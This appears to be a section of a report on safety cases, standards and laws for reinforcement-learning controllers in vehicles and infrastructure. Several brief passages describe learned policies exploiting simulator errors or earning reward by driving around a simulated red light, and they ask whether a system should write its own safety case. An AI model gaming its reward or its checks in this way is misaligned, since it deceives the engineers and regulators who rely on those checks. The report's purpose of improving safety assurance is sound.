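AMLAS-RL deals mainly with a policy that engineers train, test and then install. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed an argument for a system that continues to learn in service. Their top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four others:

- The present configuration is safe.
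- The system can change its behaviour without introducing a new hazard.
- If it can't, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The cooling controller that retrains every day fits this structure well. Each day's policy is a new configuration, and the plant's fixed rules are the fail-safe state. A safe fallback is not enough, however, because the handover can also cause harm. For example, a car that returns control to its driver at high speed may be more dangerous during the handover than before or after it.

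Bragg and Habli list what engineers would have to show, but leave the supporting evidence outside the scope of their paper. They recommend monitoring leading indicators, which are warning signs that appear before an accident, but acknowledge that choosing them requires understanding how the policy behaves. They also ask whether a learning system should update its own safety case, an idea they call highly contentious. If the system wrote its own safety argument, the argument would lose much of the independence that makes it credible.

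Sivakumar's thesis contains a safety case for the Quanser QCar, a physical scale-model car for teaching and research. Its policy, which other researchers had already developed, drives it across an indoor four-way junction without traffic lights. Up to three other cars approach the junction, each driving cautiously or aggressively at one of five speeds between 0.3 and 1.5 metres per second.

The hazard analysis produced two goals, preventing collisions and preventing unintended acceleration. Sivakumar derived requirements from them, including one that the car avoid a collision at least 96 per cent of the time. That allows one collision in 25 crossings, which may be acceptable for a model car in a laboratory. Sivakumar set no separate requirement for unintended acceleration because both goals aim to prevent collisions.

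This safety case applies the AMLAS stages for scoping, requirements and deployment but omits those for data management, learning and verification. Its evidence comes from the earlier research, including simulations of four crossing scenarios. Those simulations show that the policy can avoid collisions, but four scenarios are little evidence that it meets the required 96 per cent rate. Another requirement is that the car perform as expected in every situation it may encounter, which no finite set of tests could establish. The example is useful for showing how to set out an argument, but calling it complete, as Imrie and colleagues do, is an overstatement.

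*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller example for supervised learning, a safety case for a machine-learning component in a pedestrian emergency braking system. According to Sivakumar, the whole project took about two years. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber Physical System* (2025) proposes a framework for reinforcement learning and demonstrates it in three applications in small autonomous vehicles.

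### Confirmation bias

The best-known objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to explain away signs that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 supports her concern. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the dangers that led to the fire.

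Learned controllers make the problem worse in some ways. Developers can train many policies, choose the one with the best score and then find a plausible explanation for its behaviour. Language models also make the text of an argument easier to produce. Sivakumar had GPT-4, a 2023 model, write safety cases and compared them with three published ones. The generated cases were moderately accurate and very similar in meaning to the published ones. Sivakumar warns that such models can invent false information. A fluent argument may also make missing evidence harder to notice.

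Independent review is the usual response. Paterson and colleagues require verification to be independent of development and recommend that testers choose difficult cases with an "adversarial mindset". The delivery vehicle results support this advice. The policy met its requirements in the internal tests, random verification tests and model checking, and only the trials designed to cause trouble gave evidence that it might not.

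Independent reviewers can still miss errors, however. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod project's independent adviser for failing to check the work properly. The vehicle's verification team used the developers' simulator and safety requirements, so an error in either could mislead both teams.

A safety case can also include the evidence against each claim and the developers' response. A reviewer would record the result of 57.6 per cent as evidence against the claim that the vehicle completes at least 60 per cent of missions. The developers could then improve the policy and run new tests, or narrow the claim to missions that start more than 0.3 metres from the obstacle, provided that operators can enforce that distance. A later reader could check either response. Recording counter-evidence makes a known problem harder to omit, but it doesn't eliminate bias, because somebody still has to look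 for that evidence.

### What robust constrained training could add

Robust constrained reinforcement learning could contribute to all six stages. During scoping, engineers would describe the operating environment partly as ranges for quantities such as the vehicle's load, motor strength and floor grip. If training found no policy that met the budgets across these ranges, the engineers would have a reason to narrow the ranges, though the algorithm might have missed an acceptable policy.

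The second stage would add a robustness requirement, which the vehicle lacks. Paterson and colleagues expect every component to have robustness requirements as well as performance requirements. Their stop-sign detector, for example, must remain accurate as rain, fog, glare, lighting, damage and partial obstruction vary, and the levels they list for these conditions give 1,728 combinations. Imrie and colleagues test their vehicle under a single set of dynamics. A robustness requirement would limit collisions to 10 per cent for all dynamics in an uncertainty set.

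In data management, the training plan would have to define that set and give evidence that the real vehicle lies within it. The verification team should choose its own test conditions, including some just outside the set, to measure how quickly performance declines there.

In the learning stage, budgets would replace the fixed penalties of 0.1 and 10. For the limit on unsafe zones, engineers could add a counter to the state and assign a cost of 1 when it reaches 21. The expected undiscounted cost would then equal the share of missions that break the limit, so a budget of 0.05 would allow one in 20. The evidence for the safety claim would still have to come from tests of the finished policy, because the error bounds proved for robust algorithms are often far too loose to support it.

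For verification, the team could reuse the worst dynamics found during training as test cases. They could also replace each estimated probability in the Markov chain with an interval, as robust shields do, and calculate the highest collision probability that the intervals allow. After deployment, engineers could compare the vehicle's measured response with the uncertainty set and restrict the vehicle's use if the response fell outside the set.

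None of this would directly have fixed the vehicle's weakness near the obstacle, which appeared under the training dynamics from starting positions that random placement may seldom produce. Training with a heavier load or a weaker motor would not make those positions more common. The developers would need to include more of them in training, or give them a separate budget so that good results elsewhere could not offset failures there.

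## What standards and laws require

A company can write a safety case for its own use, but regulators and customers may also demand evidence of safety in a particular form. These demands come from laws, regulations, and standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Few of these documents mention RL, so engineers usually have to work out how a general requirement applies to a learned policy.

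### Four standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles (second edition, 2018), applies when a fault such as a frozen speed sensor causes an automated car to hit a lorry. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a person could control it, and the rating determines how strict the development process must be. At the highest rating, random hardware failures that could cause the hazard should occur less than once per 100 million hours. This target doesn't help with a driving policy that follows a lorry too closely on a wet road, because that is a design error, not a random hardware failure.

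ISO 21448:2022 covers harm from a function that performs inadequately without any fault, such as when a car follows too closely even though every part works. Engineers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, then try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Most mistakes by an RL policy fall under this standard, including those it learned by exploiting a simulator's errors.

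ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adapts both standards to AI. It covers the choice of AI method, training data, testing and monitoring in operation, so it would apply if, say, the network had trained on too few wet roads. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. In a June 2026 presentation, ISO and the British standards body BSI proposed a full ISO 8800, dated 2029, as a common framework for AI in vehicles, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

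UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product. It sets no maximum crash rate, but it lists topics and pitfalls that the safety case must address. A developer who leaves one out must justify the omission.

One crash can involve all four standards if, for example, the brakes were weaker than specified, the policy left too small a gap, its training covered only dry roads, and the car's safety case assumed that the car would never drive in rain.

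### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, and is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

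Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, describes five main duties for manufacturers:

- Run a safety management system that covers development, production and use, with regular internal and external audits.
- Submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
- Test by simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible.
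- Record safety-related data in the vehicle in a standard format that investigators can retrieve.
- Monitor vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.

The rules rely on these duties more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained to the World Forum (quoted in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The requirements for driving itself are qualitative. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision and must be at least as good as that of a competent and careful human driver.

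The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, supported the global regulation but objected to both requirements. It argued that an absolute ban on causing collisions doesn't account for hidden road users and the physics of stopping, and that nobody has defined the human driver precisely enough to measure against. The second objection is hard to dismiss because the choice of human baseline greatly affects Waymo's published results. The first is weaker because the ban covers only collisions the vehicle causes, not every collision it is involved in, a distinction that responsibility-sensitive safety also makes.

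According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper of September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. The drafting group has a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for the final drafts.

The duty to show that simulation is credible affects RL most directly. According to the Alliance, the draft's provisions extend to the qualifications of the people who run the simulation tools. They cover simulation used as safety evidence, so a manufacturer could presumably train a policy in a crude, fast simulator and test it in a more accurate one. That is reasonable, since the authority needs to know how the finished policy drives. But an assessor who examines only the test simulator may not learn which errors in the training simulator the policy could have exploited.

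### Legal force in the EU, UK and US

Regulation 185 was still a draft after the June vote, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July 2026. It will be adopted and enter into force on the same day unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object within six months. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the vote, which was too early for Regulation 185.

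The European Union already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. It is also a party to the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 will apply there on adoption unless the EU objects or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation yet.

Britain is also a party, and Gardner (2026), of the law firm Shoosmiths, expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements for approval in the UK. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds British rules on authorisation, licensing and supervision in use, many of which still need secondary legislation. The Act's safety standard, which resembles the UN one, requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

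The global regulation has no automatic effect in US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process for incorporating all or part of the regulation, and to notify the World Forum if it decides it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Federal vehicle standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to check its own compliance, and "unreasonable risk" doesn't meet that requirement.

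The US regulator, NHTSA, is working on voluntary guidance instead. On 31 July 2026, it invited comments on possible chapters, with a deadline a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One chapter would cover behavioural competencies, the abilities a car needs in particular situations, such as giving way to an ambulance. Others would cover work zones, emergency responders, safety cases and advanced testing. Two of these topics match the robotaxi incidents of 2026, in which a collision cost could have stayed at zero.

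A list of competencies could help engineers choose cost functions for training, because each competency names a behaviour to measure, but the list doesn't set the budgets for those costs. The Alliance similarly complained that the UN draft did not specify how to assess a competency or what would count as a failure.

The United States already requires incident reporting, and NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) proposes to extend the requirement with modifications. The Alliance wants the UN reporting thresholds to match the American ones. It objects that an injury threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy.

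### AI and learning after approval

The global regulation does not mandate any specific technology, so an RL policy must meet the same requirements as hand-written software. Manufacturers and authorities will also use a guidance document that explains both UN texts. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a draft from May, adds explanations and examples but no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the November version includes driving performance, test environments, safety cases and monitoring among its main topics, but not AI. The World Forum may adopt the document in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

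UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), an earlier, non-binding paper, gives the World Forum's position on learning after approval. It recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment, and that updates do not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. This suits a policy that engineers train, test and freeze, and leaves little room for a car that adjusts its own policy on the road, though the paper doesn't define "significantly".

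UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to identify the software that affects an approved system, assess each update, and seek a new or extended approval where needed. A retrained policy is new software even if the program code stays the same, because its weights have changed.

A separate UN group has been working on AI since 2025. UNECE's *AI*, the proposal that led to the group, argued that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how AI features are developed. The group's draft reference document of June 2026 covers risks such as poorly defined intended use, lack of robustness, shifts in the data, insufficient test coverage and changes in operating conditions. All of these apply to RL, but GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the draft, the group's definitions and its risk catalogue do not mention RL. According to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence*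 (2026), the group now has until June 2027 to submit a formal document.

Its members disagree about how much to require. Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements for datasets, test thresholds and repeated evaluation throughout a vehicle's life. The United States marked parts of the June draft as outside the group's mandate. In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested auditing how a manufacturer manages AI. GlobalAutoRegs describes this as a way to avoid AI-specific product tests and re-approval of model updates.

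The same month, Japan raised a related problem with end-to-end systems, which use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from sensor data to driving decisions. Using a single model makes it hard to reproduce a decision or find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying such issues before amending the rules. Training with RL can make the cause of a bad decision harder to find, because it may lie in a reward function that the car no longer uses after training.

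### Power, cooling and other resource systems

IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) is the basic functional safety standard for industrial equipment. It focuses on safety functions, such as a switch that shuts down servers before they overheat, and rates them in four safety integrity levels. To reach even the lowest level, a safety function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate by failure-free operation alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years at a single plant.

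Engineers can avoid this burden by keeping the policy out of the safety function. The standard then allows ordinary development of the policy, as long as nobody claims it causes danger less often than once per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. Suppose a cooling policy would let a server room overheat once a year, and an independent cut-out fails one time in 1,000 when needed. The room would overheat without protection about once in 1,000 years. If the policy and the cut-out share a faulty thermometer, however, their failures are no longer independent and this calculation doesn't hold.

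The 2010 edition does not mention RL. It lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and does not recommend it at the three higher levels, so a developer who uses it at those levels has to justify the choice.

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report, discusses AI in functional safety more fully. It distinguishes between AI that makes safety decisions, AI that affects a safety function only indirectly, and AI that engineers have separated well enough to have no effect on it. It also groups AI methods by whether existing standards are sufficient, extra measures could fill the gaps, or no adequate measures exist. An RL policy's group depends partly on its size, since engineers can check every entry in a small table of actions but not every input to a large network. The report contains no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

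Grid rules mostly concern outcomes and staff. In North America, mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and to staff their control rooms with certified operators. These duties don't change when an RL policy recommends switching a line. NERC has also published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations, which treats it as support for human operators. That approach suits a policy that gives advice, but it leaves open how to assess one that switches lines on its own every five minutes.

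In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the AI, use it only where it is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. Luo and colleagues' chiller controller had most of these protections. The guidance covers machine learning in general and isn't binding.

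### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed.

The Act's explanatory recitals are narrower than this definition, which on its own could cover almost any controller in a power grid. They describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect that infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for it to function. Their examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres.

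By that reading, a shield that uses machine learning to stop a policy from overloading a power line would be a safety component. A policy that only finds the cheapest water temperature in a data centre probably would not, especially if a separate cut-out protects the servers. A policy that relieves overloaded lines by rearranging substations is harder to classify, because it protects the grid but may also be necessary for the grid to operate. Its developer would be unwise to assume it is exempt. A hotel's cooling valves are outside the listed sectors.

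The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, data governance, logs, human oversight and suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. For critical infrastructure, the provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself. Developers of systems that continue to learn must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, as when a taxi policy sends few cars to a district and recorded demand there then falls.

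Separate EU laws cover vehicles. The AI Act's detailed duties do not apply directly to AI in type-approved cars, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July and delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

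The EU AI Act refers to machine learning in general, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system name reinforcement learning (RL) as one kind and exclude some conventional mathematical optimisation. Two controllers that do the same job in the same power station could therefore be subject to different legal requirements, even if the one that uses RL is safer.

### Which instruments cover reinforcement learning

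The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in unlabelled data. The agency explicitly left RL to a later issue of the paper, so the guidance does not apply to an RL autopilot. Developers of RL cars have no such explicit limit and have to work out how far general rules apply.

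| Instrument | Subject | Status | Coverage of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Malfunctions in vehicle electronics | Voluntary standard | Not at all |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Harm from vehicle functions without a fault | Voluntary standard | General terms |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | General terms, as AI |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Voluntary standard | General terms, as machine learning |
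| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving | Adopted June 2026, needs national action | General terms |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of automated vehicles | Draft until at least January 2027 | General terms |
| NHTSA guidance | Automated driving, including competencies | Open for comment, voluntary | General terms |
| IEC 61508:2010 | Safety functions in industrial equipment | Voluntary standard | Not at all |
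| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | AI in functional safety | Technical report | General terms, as AI |
| NERC standards | Reliability of the power grid | Mandatory in the United States | Not at all |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | AI in industrial control | Voluntary | General terms, as machine learning |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI | In force, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | General terms, but RL named in guidelines |
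| Aviation concept paper | Machine learning in aviation | Guidance | Left to a later issue |

An instrument marked "Not at all" can still apply to a developer's RL system. For example, an overloaded power line breaks the same reliability rules whether an RL policy or a person caused the overload.

### How to justify an uncertainty set

None of these instruments specifies how to choose or justify the range of dynamics over which a policy must stay within its limits. The UN rules come closest, since they require manufacturers to describe the operational design domain, including road conditions and weather, and to show that their simulation is credible. An assessor can learn from the description that a car will drive on wet roads, but not how far its simulated braking may differ from its real braking there.

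To fill this gap, a standard or law would have to specify the distance or parameter ranges that define the set, the confidence level with which the real system lies inside it, and the number of measurements needed. An assessor would also need to know how quickly the policy's performance declines just outside the set. At present, one manufacturer could call a policy robust after varying friction by 5 per cent, and another could do so after varying it by 50 per cent.

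Sharing a policy between vehicles makes the choice harder. British officials have considered letting a supplier get approval for an automated driving system as a separate unit, which car makers could then install. This would avoid repeated assessments, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their paper lists unclear legal responsibility and withheld information among the problems. For an RL policy, the uncertainty set would have to cover the brakes, tyres and steering of every vehicle that might use it. The officials suggest also validating the system in the vehicles.

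### Which constraint matches a risk target

Engineers could translate the UN requirements into three different mathematical limits. A ban on causing collisions, read literally, is a limit that applies at every step. "Unreasonable risk" suggests a maximum probability of harm but doesn't specify the number. The comparison with a careful human driver suggests a crash rate, which an expected-cost budget could represent.

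IEC 61508 gives failure rates per hour, which engineers have to convert into limits per decision. At its rate of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, a controller that makes ten decisions a second may fail dangerously in only one decision out of 3.6 billion, while one that decides every five minutes may do so in one out of 1.2 million. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the corresponding discounted cost budgets are about 0.000000028 and 0.000083, a 3,000-fold difference for the same hourly target.

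A more frequent warning sign would be easier to train on. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which tested how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

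That supports using distance as a cost, but it doesn't show what the budget should be. Suppose one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, and a threshold flags 80 per cent of those stretches and 20 per cent of the rest. Only about one flag in 25,000 would then precede a crash. A policy could halve its flags by keeping longer gaps in safe traffic, with little effect on its crash rate.

What counts as harm can also be disputed. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals among the "other road users" in the UN rules, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to explore the question further. In the meantime, engineers who define a collision penalty have to decide whether it covers animals such as dogs.

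### When retraining voids approval

Under the World Forum's 2024 paper, the treatment of an update depends on whether it significantly modifies a certified function. This test is hard to apply to a learned policy, because its behaviour can change while its function stays the same. After retraining, a car might still "keep a safe distance" but brake half a second later when a motorcycle cuts in. Nobody has set a threshold for these changes, such as a maximum share of test scenarios in which the new policy may act differently or a maximum rise in a measured penalty score.

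The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but a change in a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the first assessment. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, which retrains every day, would be a useful test of this exception if it counted as high-risk. Its developers couldn't predict each day's network weights, but they could fix the inputs, the 59 limits on commands and the tests that each new version must pass. It is uncertain whether authorities would accept a fixed procedure as a predetermined change.

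Under the Dutch proposal, an authority would audit how the manufacturer controls its updates rather than assess the model itself. This could work well for frequent small changes. But an audited process can still produce a bad driving policy, so the authority would also need test results for individual updates or prompt reports from the road.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so there is no government approval for retraining to void. They must recall vehicles if a safety defect appears. This system shortens the delay before a release, but the public bears more of the risk if the company's tests miss a problem.

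### Whether RL needs its own rules

Industry groups have consistently preferred technology-neutral rules. CLEPA and OICA, which represent suppliers and car makers, argued in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) that existing vehicle regulations still worked for machine learning as manufacturers then used it. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA praised the UN rules for letting suppliers support different functions and vehicle designs. These groups have a commercial interest in flexible rules, but public bodies support a similar approach. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators backed performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones in its comments to NHTSA (AAMVA, 2026).

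The best argument for neutrality is that the harm does not depend on the training method, so a pedestrian needs the same protection from an RL policy as from hand-written code. RL is also hard to define for legal purposes, as the dispute over Google's data-centre cooling system shows, and many driving models combine it with imitation. A rule that applied only to RL would give companies a reason to call their method something else and could become outdated as methods change.

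Supporters of more specific rules can cite the complaint that led to the UN group, which was that authorities don't know how to audit AI development. General guidance on machine learning helps only partly, because it concentrates on datasets. An auditor who checks a dataset for missing pedestrians may not think to check whether a policy can earn more reward by driving around a simulated red light. Rewards, cost budgets, exploration on live equipment and the range of simulated dynamics have no close equivalent in supervised learning, so Imrie and colleagues had to reinterpret much of AMLAS.

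These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the level of safety and the other concerns the evidence for it. A separate crash limit for RL would make little sense, but there is a much better case for guidance on what assessors should request when a controller has certain features. If it was trained in a simulator, they could ask for the range of dynamics simulated and the measurements that support that range. If it learned from a reward, they could ask for the reward formula and the results of tests for loopholes. If it continues to learn, they could ask which changes the developer has ruled out. This guidance would apply whatever the company calls its method, and the UN guidance document could include it before the 2029 amendments.
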